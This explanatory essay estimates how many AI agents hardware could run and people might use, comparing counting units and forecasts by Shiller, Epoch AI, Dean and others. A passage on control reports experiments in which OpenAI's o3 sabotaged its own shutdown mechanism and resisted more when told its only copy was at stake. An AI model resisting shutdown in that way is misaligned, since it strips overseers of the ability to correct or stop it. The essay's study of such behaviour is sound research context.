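# Evaluating future scenarios in which AI agents vastly outnumber humans

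## What it means for AI agents to outnumber humans

Many forecasts of advanced AI describe a future in which AI agents vastly outnumber people. An AI agent is software, built on a trained AI model, that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools to do things like search the web, write and run code, send messages and place orders. About eight billion people are alive today, and forecasts of the number of agents range from millions to hundreds of billions. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect billions of highly capable agents soon. They cite Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who predicted "billions of these agents" in June 2025.

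Writers have concluded from such numbers that agents would do most of the world's work, hold most of its claims to moral concern, or escape human control through sheer quantity. There is also a philosophical argument that finding oneself human is evidence against a future populated mostly by AI minds. All of these depend on counting something, but not the same thing. Each person has one body, one memory and one working day, so a count of any of these gives the same total, but for AI agents the totals differ because of how the underlying software runs.

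A language model, the kind of AI system behind most current agents, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and running the finished model is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The software converts each token into a list of numbers, sends that list through the model's layers (one such trip is called a forward pass) and gets back a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights stay the same throughout. One conversation differs from another in its text so far and the stored intermediate results that the model uses to process later tokens.

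An instance, or copy, is one running process of a model, with its own context and task. A model can have as many instances at once as the hardware allows, and instances do not correspond one-to-one with machines. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that a single chip can process many conversations in parallel, and that a single conversation can move from a server in New York to one in Texas and then to one in California. An agent may consist of one instance or of a group of instances working towards the same goal.

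### What hardware could run, what people will run, and what an author supposes

A capacity estimate is the number of agents the available hardware could run, whether or not anyone runs them. A use forecast is a prediction of how many agents people will run. An illustrative scenario is an assumed number of agents that lets readers think through the consequences. The three look much alike in print because each can be written as "a billion agents" and a date.

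In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, projects separately how many digital minds people will use and how many the available computing power could run. To project use, Shiller goes through possible products, from virtual friends to military drones, and guesses how many customers each will have. To project capacity, Shiller estimates the world's future stock of AI chips, assumes that some share of it goes to digital minds, and divides that share's computing power by the amount one mind needs. Nobody knows the share, so Shiller lets it range from 0.001 to 10 per cent, which means the highest population estimate for the same stock of chips is ten thousand times the lowest. Shiller also expects demand to limit the number of digital minds before computing power does. If that is right, a capacity figure quoted as a forecast will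 usually be much too high.

Arbel and colleagues open with an illustrative scenario set in 2030, in which a household's AI assistant spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, and the copies consult other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the household's network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Arbel and colleagues use the number seventeen to make the reader ask how many AI actors the story contains, not to predict how many agents a typical home will have in 2030.

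Data on chips and memory can already show that a capacity estimate is wrong. A forecast of use can't be tested until its date arrives, and the result will depend on what is counted. For example, whether Jassy's "billions" of agents have arrived will depend on whether one counts accounts or running programs. A scenario makes no prediction, so its numbers are not evidence for other estimates or forecasts.

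### Six units and five awkward cases

Writers who compare the number of AI agents with the number of humans usually count agents in one of several units. A registered agent is an account with a name, an owner and some standing instructions, and it exists even when nothing is running. Instances running at one moment are a stock, like the phone calls in progress right now. Instances started in a year are a flow, like the calls placed in a year. A digital worker is the amount of AI activity that matches one human worker's output on tasks the AI can do, so it measures output rather than counting individual agents.

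The other two units depend more on philosophical questions. A digital mind is an AI system with traits, such as stable goals and personality, that make it a candidate for moral consideration. An observer is a being that has experiences and can reason about its own place in the world. Whether any AI agent is an observer is disputed, and it is reasonable to hold that none are.

The table applies each unit to five difficult cases. The row for digital minds uses Shiller's counting rule, and the other answers follow from the definitions.

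| Unit | One model in 100 conversations | Agent active one minute a day | Instance that thinks 50 times faster | Agent forked into two | Orchestrator with 50 sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 1 to 100 | 1 | 1 | 1, until someone registers the fork | Usually 1 |
| Instances running | 100 | 1/1,440 on average | 1 | 2 | Up to 51 |
| Instances started in a year | At least 100 | Up to 365 | 1 per job | 2 | Up to 51 per job |
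| Digital workers | Depends on output | 1/480 at human speed | Up to 50 | 1 or 2 | Depends on output |
| Digital minds | 100, if each fills its own role | 1 | 1 | 2, if each fills its own role | Usually 1 |
| Observers | 0, 1, 100 or more | 0, 1 or 365 | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0, 1 or 51 |

The hundred conversations resemble one of Shiller's examples, in which one model on one cluster of chips might act as a virtual friend to a hundred people. Shiller counts a hundred individuals, because the count depends on the interfaces that users see and not on how the hardware is arranged. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists several possible speakers behind a chatbot's "I": the model, all its concurrent instances, the one instance serving the user, or the model plus the suspended state of one conversation. The hundred conversations have a single speaker if "I" means the model, but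 a hundred speakers if it also includes the suspended state of one conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher David Chalmers prefers to identify the individual with what he calls a thread, rather than with the model. A thread is a chain of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before, and it survives even when the provider switches the user to a different model halfway through. Chalmers rejects the model as the individual because it is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, does not change during a conversation, and behaves so differently across contexts that no single character fits it.

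An enormous population of agents can be cheap to run if each is active for only one minute a day. A billion registered agents would equal about one eighth of the human population. But a day has 1,440 minutes, so if the agents' active minutes were spread evenly around the clock, only about 700,000 instances would be running at any moment, roughly the population of a mid-sized city. Each agent would also supply only 1/480 of the labour of someone working an eight-hour day, unless it worked faster than a person.

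Running AI agents faster doesn't change how many there are, but it can multiply their work by fifty, though only if the work never has to wait. An instance that drafts contracts at fifty times human speed may well replace many drafters, but one that needs a laboratory result before its next step has to wait for it, as a human would. Shiller supposes that a virtual researcher would go through ten subjective years in each calendar year, but counts it as one individual and accounts for the extra time with a separate weight.

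Forked agents are harder to count because "copy" can mean several operations. An operator may duplicate only the weights, the weights and the standing instructions, or the entire conversation up to that point. In the last case, both branches have the same record of the past, and nothing in it marks either as the original. Measured as labour, the pair counts as two if the branches take different tasks and as one if they produce the same answer. Arbel and colleagues describe a more gradual case, in which an agent receives new weights, then new instructions, then a new context, until none of the original parts remain. A registry would still show one agent with an unbroken history.

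Orchestrators, instances that split up a job and hand the parts to others, are already on the market. The makers of the language model Kimi K2.5 advertise swarms of up to 100 sub-agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) counts a controller and its internal sub-agents as one unit when they act as one system, and does not count machines, processes or calls to a provider's servers as units. Under this rule, an orchestrator with fifty sub-agents is one unit instead of fifty-one. Whether agents "act as one system" is easy to decide for fifty sub-agents searching the same archive, but much harder for the household in 2030, where one company's copies took advice from another company's model and passed work to small open-source ones.

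The observer row contains ranges because experts disagree about what would have the experience, if anything did. Beckmann and Butlin describe and reject the view of the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks too little connects one forward pass to the next for any lasting individual to span a conversation. Birch considers single forward passes and physical implementations of the model the only plausible candidates for consciousness. Beckmann and Butlin respond that every new token draws on stored results from all earlier positions. In Llama 3 70B, which they put at no more than a twentieth the size of the leading models, the prediction at the 101st token uses 64,000 such links (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions).

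Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the model as it runs in one conversation, the "virtual instance", is a serious candidate for a mind, and they add two candidates of their own that involve the persona the model adopts. The 64,000 links are good evidence that a conversation is a connected computation, but they don't establish whether anything experiences it. Beckmann and Butlin say that telling individuals apart may matter even if nothing does.

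### Shiller's digital minds

Shiller's way round this dispute is to count what people can see. It is easier to tell which systems look like candidates for moral concern than which ones are, and Shiller adds that looks will shape how society reacts in any case. The definition therefore rests on five traits:

1. desires, interests or goals that stay consistent over time and across contexts;
2. a stable and coherent personality with quirks of its own;
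3. the ability to find its way in an environment, digital or physical, and to deal with what it meets there in open-ended ways;
4. the ability to learn, grow and change its beliefs or interests;
5. general intelligence, creativity or mental flexibility.

A system need not have them all. Each trait gets 1 point for low, 2 for moderate and 3 for high, and the points add up to a sum *n* of at most 15. The mindedness score is

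*n*² / 225,

which reaches 1 when every trait is high, since 15² = 225. Squaring expresses the idea that the traits reinforce one another: intelligence makes for more agency, for instance. A system with a sum of 10 comes out about twice as minded as one with a sum of 7.

Shiller expects a virtual friend to rate moderate on dealing with an environment and high on everything else, for 14 points and a score of 0.87. A virtual employee rates low on goals of its own and on personality, moderate on environment and learning, and high on intelligence, for 9 points and a score of 0.36. The friend, which chats for six hours a week, therefore ranks well above the employee, which works around the clock. That seems about right for a measure of social presence, though it will seem odd to anyone who cares mainly about intelligence or productive power.

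The definition is based on appearances, so a company could lower its number of digital minds by giving its assistants blander personalities, without changing their capabilities. Shiller expects some firms to make their products less human-like to win acceptance. Every trait earns at least one point, so even a mindless system scores at least 25/225, or about 0.11. The score can therefore be used to weight systems that someone has already judged to have minds, but not to decide which systems have minds, because every system scores above zero.

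Authors also define "digital minds" differently, so two forecasts of them may be about different things. Shiller notes that Caviola and Saad, in their expert survey, require digital minds to have phenomenal experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. Shiller's own projections have a median of about 1.3 billion for 2050, but Shiller makes no claim about whether these digital minds have experience.

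In Shiller's account, "scale" can mean at least four things: the number of distinct individuals, the amount of cognitive work, the amount of welfare at stake, and the influence on society. Shiller mainly counts individuals, identified by the social or economic role they fill, and then adjusts for how long they are active and the degree to which they have minds.

### One data centre, counted six ways

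A hypothetical data centre has 1,000 servers. Each runs the same model and can keep 100 conversations or jobs open at once, so the site has a capacity of 100,000 instances. It serves a million people, each of whom has an AI companion with a name, a memory and a lasting personality, and talks to it for six hours a week, the figure Shiller assumes for virtual friends. It also serves businesses that use 20 million small agents, each of which runs once a day for one minute to reconcile an invoice or check a stock level.

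If use is spread evenly around the clock, six hours out of the 168 in a week means that about 35,700 companions are in conversation at any moment. The business agents add 20 million divided by 1,440, or about 13,900. The total is just under 50,000 running instances, half of what the site could hold.

Suppose companions talk in half-hour sessions, and each session starts a fresh instance with notes from earlier ones. That makes 624 starts a year per companion, or 624 million for all companions. The business agents add 7.3 billion. If each of their one-minute runs does what would take a clerk ten minutes, they do 200 million clerk-minutes of work a day. With a 480-minute working day, that equals about 417,000 digital workers.

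| Unit | Count for the same site |
|---|---|
| Instances running at an average moment | about 50,000 |
| Digital workers | about 417,000 |
| Digital minds (companions only) | 1 million |
| Registered agents | 21 million |
| Instances started in a year | about 7.9 billion |
| Observers | from 0 to about 16 trillion a year |

A journalist could truthfully report that the site runs 50,000 agents, or that it ran nearly eight billion last year, about one for every person on Earth. The two figures differ by a factor of roughly 160,000. The larger one counts agents started over a year, so the matching human figure is yearly births, not world population. The number of digital workers depends just as heavily on how much work each run is assumed to do. If each run did fifty minutes of a clerk's work, the site would have 2.1 million digital workers on the same hardware.

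The number of observers depends on which of the candidates already described counts as one. It is zero if no AI system has experiences, one if the model is the observer, and 1,000 if each server is. If each instance is an observer, the site has 50,000 at a time and 7.9 billion over a year. The count is highest if each of the forward passes Birch discusses is an observer. At an average of ten written tokens a second per running instance, the site makes about sixteen trillion of them a year.

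Weighting only partly settles which group of agents counts for more, because the ranking can change with the method of weighting even when the agents stay the same. The million companions, at 0.87 each, come to 870,000. The business agents come to 7.2 million if each is given the 0.36 of a virtual employee, which is generous. Multiplying by hours active as well, as Shiller does, puts the companions ahead by about six to one, because each is active for 312 hours a year and each business agent for six. But if business agents experience ten subjective minutes for every minute they are active, their hours grow tenfold and they are ahead again.

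### Matching the unit to the question

The digital worker is the right unit for labour, since employers and economists care about output, not how many processes produced it. But its definition covers only tasks the AI can do, so the 417,000 digital clerks are not equivalent to 417,000 employees, who also answer the phone, notice when a supplier is in trouble and train new recruits.

Assessing the moral weight of AI agents requires a count of digital minds, adjusted for time and degree of mindedness, with a separate allowance for the chance that none of them feels anything. The number of registered agents would be a poor substitute because most are dormant. The number of instances started each year could also matter to anyone who thinks that ending an instance harms it. On that view, if a site runs 50,000 instances at a time but starts and ends eight billion a year, counting only the running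 instances would leave out the possible harm of ending the others.

The argument from one's own existence treats a person as if drawn at random from all the observers who could be asking the same question. An AI invoice checker with no experiences is not an observer, so its copies don't count, however many there are. Estimates of capacity and forecasts of use are therefore relevant to the argument only when combined with a premise about which agents have experiences.

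Arbel and colleagues are most useful on the question of control, which they divide into thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties each AI action to a human who can answer for it, and a good register of agents would do much to achieve this. Thick identity sorts AI systems into groups that share coherent goals, so that sanctions fall on whatever caused the harm. They explain thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a court that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, and the court must learn to tell them apart. If each twin is content as long as either gets her way, the court should treat them as one and punish both.

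By that standard, copies count as separate agents when they work at cross purposes, but a million copies with a single goal count as one. There is little evidence about how current models regard their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments at Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when researchers told them that the machine hosted their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend concern to their copies, but such a dramatic line in a prompt might change behaviour for other reasons.

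However, even if all fifty thousand instances have the same goals, the amount of work for the person who has to read their logs still depends on how many are running and how much each one does.

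## How many agents the available hardware could run

The world's stock of AI chips limits how many instances can run at once. Nearly every estimate of that limit comes from one division:

number of agents = available computing power ÷ computing power one agent needs

Estimates range from under 10,000 agents to almost two billion. Some start from the computers that trained a single model, others from the chips one company runs for its customers or from all the AI memory factories will ship by the end of 2027. The estimates also use different figures for the hardware each agent needs, which depends on how fast it works, how much text it keeps in view and how much of a person's work it has to match.

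Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. To process a token, a language model performs about two FLOP for each weight it uses, so a model that uses 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion FLOP per token.

### Reusing the computers that trained the model

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave an early estimate in the 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Karnofsky claimed that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

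The number is so large because training a model takes far more computation than running it. To get 300 million copies, training must take as much computation as running one copy for 300 million years. If each copy needed 10^14 FLOP per second, it would use about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, so a training run of 10^30 FLOP would be enough. That is roughly 50,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

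Karnofsky's figure is an amount of computation, like a number of person-years, so it does not determine how many copies could run at the same time. If training took 100 days, the same computers could do that much computation 3.65 times in a year, enough to run about 1.1 billion copies at once. They could run only 150 million if training took two years.

For models that already exist, the same division gives much smaller numbers. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Karnofsky's at Open Philanthropy, assumed that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which implies that the training computers performed 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At an assumed 10^12 FLOP per token, they could process 3 million tokens per second. Davidson allowed each copy 10 tokens per second, a generous estimate of the rate at which a person writes, speaks and thinks combined, and calculated that the computers could run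 300,000 copies.

A longer calculation from 2024 started from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model whose training took about 900 billion times as much computation as processing one token. If every future model had the same ratio, a bigger training run would not allow more copies, because the computation needed per token would grow in proportion. Computers that finished the training in 100 days could always process about 104,000 tokens a second, enough for 7,800 human equivalents if a person processes 10 words a second, or 90,000 at human typing speed. With GPT-4's ratio, the result is between about 50,000 and 6 million human equivalents, depending on the assumed human speed and on how many of GPT-4's weights are used to process each token.

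The ratio should rise as models grow. When developers make a model ten times larger, they usually also train it on about ten times as much text, so training takes a hundred times as much computation and running the model only ten times as much. If training takes equally long, each such step multiplies the number of copies that could run by ten. Davidson expected 3 million copies of a GPT-5 built this way and 30 million of a GPT-6. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed in 2024 that running costs would not grow, because GPT-4 cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release. He arrived at perhaps 100 million human equivalents.

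All these figures treat a token of AI output as worth about as much as a token of human thought. The 2024 calculation included a correction for this. If a model needs 1,000 tokens where a person needs one, the estimated population is 1,000 times smaller. The correction matters most for models that reason at length before they answer. Long reasoning lets developers reach a given level of ability with less training, but each task takes more computing power. The first human-level AIs could therefore arrive sooner, but fewer of them could run at once.

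### OpenAI's digital workers in 2025

In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy with the chips it already had. Epoch AI worked out how many tokens OpenAI's models produced in a day, then divided that by the number of tokens in a human working day.

Epoch AI used news reports to estimate OpenAI's total computing power at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a common unit for comparing AI hardware, based on Nvidia's H100 chip. About 44 per cent of the total, or 480,000, ran models, and the rest went to training and experiments. Chips rarely reach their rated speed when they serve users, so Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's ran at 5 to 30 per cent of it, which comes to around 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Dividing the daily FLOP by the FLOP per token gives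 roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

A separate estimate comes from usage data. ChatGPT was probably handling about 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for software developers who connect to the model directly brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined this with the hardware estimate and got a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, more than 30 trillion a day, so OpenAI's figure is at least plausible.

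Converting tokens into workers is much less certain. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers, if GPT-5 and a person need the same number of tokens for the same job.

GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would fill, but it needs many more for software work. Epoch AI used a study by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day of such work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would cover one day's work by 2.4 to 24 million people.

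Epoch AI combined the two conversions and estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of the interval is about 750 times the bottom. Better data on OpenAI's chips would narrow the interval only a little, because the number of tokens needed for a day's work ranges from 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of 33.

Seven million is more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer, though the comparison holds only for tasks that GPT-5 could do.

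Some earlier estimates divided the available computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. A brain running all day would then use 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, so OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would support about 116,000 workers, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000.

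The brain-based figure is low because it assumes each agent needs 10^15 FLOP per second. At 380 words a minute, or about 8.4 tokens a second, GPT-5 would need between 0.8 and 5 trillion FLOP per second, which is 200 to 1,200 times less. The brain calculation also counts 24 hours of computing a day for a worker who works eight hours, which lowers the figure by another factor of three.

The brain is a poor guide to how much computation an AI needs for tasks that current models can already do, since anyone with access to a model can estimate this more directly by counting the tokens it uses. The brain figure could still be about right for an AI that does everything a person can do, if the abilities that current models lack turn out to need much more computation.

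### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

Counting FLOP can overstate how many agents a chip can serve, because data must reach the chip's processors before they can compute with it. The model's weights and each conversation's stored intermediate results, known as the KV cache, sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and expensive kind of memory right beside the processors. To write one new token, the chip has to read both the weights and the cache, and with long texts the reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

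Operators save time by serving many conversations together, because the chip can read the weights once and use them to write one token in each. But each conversation has its own text and so needs its own cache, which takes up memory and adds to what the chip must read at every step. Once the caches fill the memory, the chip can't take on another agent without slowing down badly, even if its processors are idle much of the time.

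Agents fill memory faster than ordinary chats because they keep long documents, code and records of their earlier steps in context. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, over 85 per cent of the tokens agents use come from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Rereading cached text takes little computation, but the cache takes up memory. An agent waiting for a web page to load does no computation, yet its cache stays in memory unless the operator moves it to slower storage.

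Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text each request includes. That is enough to run 60 million to 2.4 billion agents at once at human thinking speed. Both ends of the range assume the same chips and model, so the 40-fold difference comes only from the length of the text.

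Two chips can therefore be equally fast at arithmetic and still support different numbers of agents. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed, but the H200 has 76 per cent more memory. For this reason, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the connections between them as well as by FLOP per second. Li's index assumes that each agent has 262,000 tokens of cached text, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73 per cent of the world's capacity for such agents, but only half of the world's total peak arithmetic speed.

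### A million fast copies in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within three years. Its hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), calculates the memory limit for a unit of specialised hardware that a leading AI company might build for itself by 2027.

The unit has 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes at 4 bits per weight, and Dean sets aside 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for caches. Dean calculates that this is enough for 440 copies if each keeps 20,000 tokens of text in its context, which requires a 25-gigabyte cache per copy. A thousand units could hold 440,000 copies.

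The 25-gigabyte figure is fairly optimistic because it depends on heavy compression. For a model with the dimensions Dean gives, a full cache would take at least ten times as much memory. Longer texts would also reduce the number of copies each unit could hold, from 440 to about 34 at the 262,000 tokens in Li's index.

Memory also limits the speed of each copy. At every step, the hardware reads 5 terabytes of weights and 11 terabytes of caches. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second. An operator who wants faster copies can spread the model over ten units and serve only ten copies on them. Each copy then writes 1,350 tokens a second, but the thousand units support just 1,000 copies. With copies 30 times faster but 440 times fewer, total output falls by a factor of about 15. A company might accept that for urgent research but probably not for reconciling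 invoices.

Dean expects the leading company to have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and to use 6 per cent of them to run AI researchers. That would be enough to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. Dean's quarterly table gives a lower estimate for the same date, of 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. The first estimate implies 2.6 times as much total output as the table, so the million is best treated as a rough order of magnitude.

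The 6 per cent is a choice within the scenario. Dean keeps it low because AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments, which take another 35 per cent. If the company used all its chips for copies, it could run about 17 times as many at the same speed.

Dean says the forecasts of chip production and ownership depend little on the scenario, while the rest depend on it much more. The production forecast has held up so far. Dean projected a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million. The forecasts of how many copies will run, and how fast, are harder to check because Dean assumes that AI-run research will shrink the best model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion while making it far more capable.

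### All the memory shipped through 2027

The most recent estimate covers the whole world. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise a report that Jason Li wrote for Epoch AI in October 2026. Li starts from memory because the supply of HBM limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. The method has three steps:

1. Project how much HBM manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027.
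2. Convert it into the number of GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip in the Blackwell family, that manufacturers could build with it.
3. Multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at the same time.

According to the listing in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the available hardware could run 33 to 171 million concurrent agents on the most capable (frontier) models. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

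The available hardware could run many more agents on more efficient open models, whose weights anyone can download. Under Li's central hardware assumption, it could run about 1.9 billion agents on one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is 11 to 58 times as many as on frontier models.

Outsiders can measure how many agents a chip can run when the model is open. NVIDIA describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding jobs, including pauses for tool use, and counts how many agents a system can serve without falling below a set speed. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 served 57.5 agents and an H200 served 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*.

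If Li used a similar figure, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. The estimate for frontier models would then imply one to five agents per chip. That seems low compared with 57.5, but frontier models may be much larger and their agents may keep more text in context.

Laboratories don't publish the size of their closed models or how many sessions each chip serves, so outsiders have to infer the number of sessions per chip from indirect evidence such as prices. Epoch AI lists the cost of an hour of agent work as one of Li's inputs. For example, if renting a chip cost three dollars an hour and providing an agent's work cost one dollar an hour, the chip would have to be serving about three agents at once.

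Benchmark results are also an unreliable basis for estimating a world total. The jobs in the benchmark average about 27,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of what Li's index assumes. On that index one GB300 equals eight H200s, but in the benchmark it serves 41 times as many agents as one H200. One likely reason is that the H200, an older chip, can barely reach the required speed with such a large model. iXBT reported that when Epoch AI checked the index against another open model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the calculated output.

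The total memory bandwidth of AI chips, the rate at which they can read data, is easier to establish. Epoch AI estimates it by multiplying quarterly shipments of each chip by that chip's bandwidth. The main difficulty is that Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales as one category, so Epoch AI has to estimate when customers switched from one to the other. Uncertainty about which versions of other chips customers bought puts the total anywhere from 68 to 75 million terabytes a second, a much narrower range than Li's for frontier agents, which spans a factor of five.

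Li and Bye convert agents into workers by counting hours. A nonstop session runs for 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so the frontier agents could work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. This conversion leaves out the agents' speed and the quality of their work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met its standard for an employee.

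### How much of the hardware the leading laboratories hold

Li counts all the new memory as available for agents, but companies will use much of it for other work, such as training models, generating images and choosing what people see in their social media feeds. Some of the hardware shipped by the end of 2027 will also not yet be installed in a data centre.

No single developer controls most of the supply either. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent. With the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total is probably still under half. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but perhaps half of that goes to cloud customers, recommendation systems and other uses outside their laboratories.

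These shares greatly reduce the number of frontier agents that one company could run. If OpenAI held 12 per cent of Li's hardware and again used 44 per cent of it to run models, it would have room for about 2 to 9 million sessions. That share could rise, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the industry. Dean expects the leading company to have 15 to 20 per cent by the end of 2027.

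### Where the estimates really disagree

| Estimate | Result | Unit | Date | Hardware assumed | Most sensitive input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Several hundred million | Copies running for a year each | Made in 2022, for the first human-level AI | Computers that trained it | Ratio of training to running costs |
| Davidson | 300,000 | Copies at 10 tokens a second | For GPT-4, released in 2023 | Computers that trained GPT-4 | FLOP per token |
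| Fixed-ratio calculation | 7,800 to 6 million | Human equivalents | Made in 2024, for any future model | Computers that trained it | Ratio of training to running costs |
| Epoch AI | 7 million | Digital workers | October 2025 | OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents | Tokens in a day's work |
| Brain-based method | 100,000 | Brain equivalents | October 2025 | The same OpenAI chips | FLOP per second of a brain |
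| Dean | 1 million | Copies at 50 times human speed | End of 2027 | 6% of one company's computing power | Size of the model |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | 33 to 171 million | Sessions running at once | Through 2027 | All AI memory shipped from 2025 | Agents per chip |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | Sessions running at once | Through 2027 | The same memory | Agents per chip |

Dean's estimate of a million copies and Li's of 33 to 171 million are compatible if we compare only the number of copies. Dean's copies run on about 1 per cent of the 100 million H100-equivalents expected worldwide by the end of 2027. With the same number of copies per chip, the whole stock would run about 100 million, which is well within Li's range. But each of Dean's copies would think 50 times as fast as a person, whereas Li counts sessions of today's models. Dean and Li disagree about how much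 more efficient models and chips will become by the end of 2027.

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers is also reasonably consistent with Li's later total. Scaled up from 480,000 H100-equivalents to 100 million, it gives about 1.5 billion workers, while Li's total matches the working hours of 140 to 700 million employees. That gap is small given that the 90 per cent interval on Epoch AI's estimate spans a factor of 750. The difference between 171 million and 1.9 billion sessions comes from running a different model on the same memory.

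The brain-based and token-based methods conflict, giving answers 70 times apart for the same chips. They assume different amounts of computation to do a person's work, and nobody can settle the right amount for tasks that AI can't yet do. Karnofsky and the fixed-ratio calculation also make conflicting assumptions about whether the computation needed to run AI will grow as fast as the computation needed to train it.

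The range for frontier agents, by contrast, is wide mainly because outsiders lack data. The laboratories know how many sessions each chip serves, and publishing that number would narrow Li's estimate more than a better chip count would.

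## How many agents people are expected to use

The AI memory shipped by the end of 2027 may have room for anything from tens of millions of agents to almost two billion, but people will run only as many as they are willing to pay for. Someone with a good AI tutor gains little from a second one, while a drug company might keep adding AI researchers as long as their discoveries were worth more than the cost of running the agents. The number of agents in use will therefore depend heavily on which jobs people give them.

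### Shiller's sixteen products

Shiller assumes that companies will build digital minds, AI systems with traits that make them candidates for moral consideration, only to serve some purpose. The forecast therefore goes product by product, in three groups:

- companions: virtual friends, guides such as tutors and therapists, virtual pets, robot pets, robot lovers and robot nannies;
- workers: virtual assistants, employees and researchers, robot assistants, robot labourers and military drones;
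- actors: characters in games and role-play ("pretense partners"), simulated people who live in virtual worlds ("simulants"), avatars of the dead, and free agents that pursue their own goals.

For each product, Shiller judges how minded it would be and how many hours it would run, then estimates when a viable version will go on sale, how many potential customers it has and how quickly they will adopt it. All of these inputs are uncertain, so the result for any year is a range.

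Shiller takes the potential customers for robot pets to be people who would otherwise get an animal, and expects a growing share of them to choose a robot once a good one exists, perhaps in ten years. For virtual employees, he starts with the number of companies that have white-collar staff. Virtual pets are more like computer games, which people buy and soon abandon, so he counts the licences sold in a year and assumes that each pet is active for between 5 and 100 hours.

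Some of these choices raise the total. Shiller counts a person's AI friend, therapist and secretary as three systems, although one system might fill all three roles. Other choices lower the total, since Shiller leaves out minds that people create but never use, such as a million drones in a military warehouse, and does not model free agents that copy themselves.

The table gives Shiller's projections for 2050 for some of the products.

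| Product | Median | Mean | 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | 808 million | 1.36 billion | 6.11 billion |
| Virtual friends | 170 million | 1.11 billion | 8.18 billion |
| Game and role-play characters | 119 million | 2.47 billion | 21.7 billion |
| Robot pets | 104 million | 262 million | 1.54 billion |
| Robot labourers | 4 million | 460 million | 2.89 billion |
| Virtual researchers | 372,000 | 862 million | 5.99 billion |
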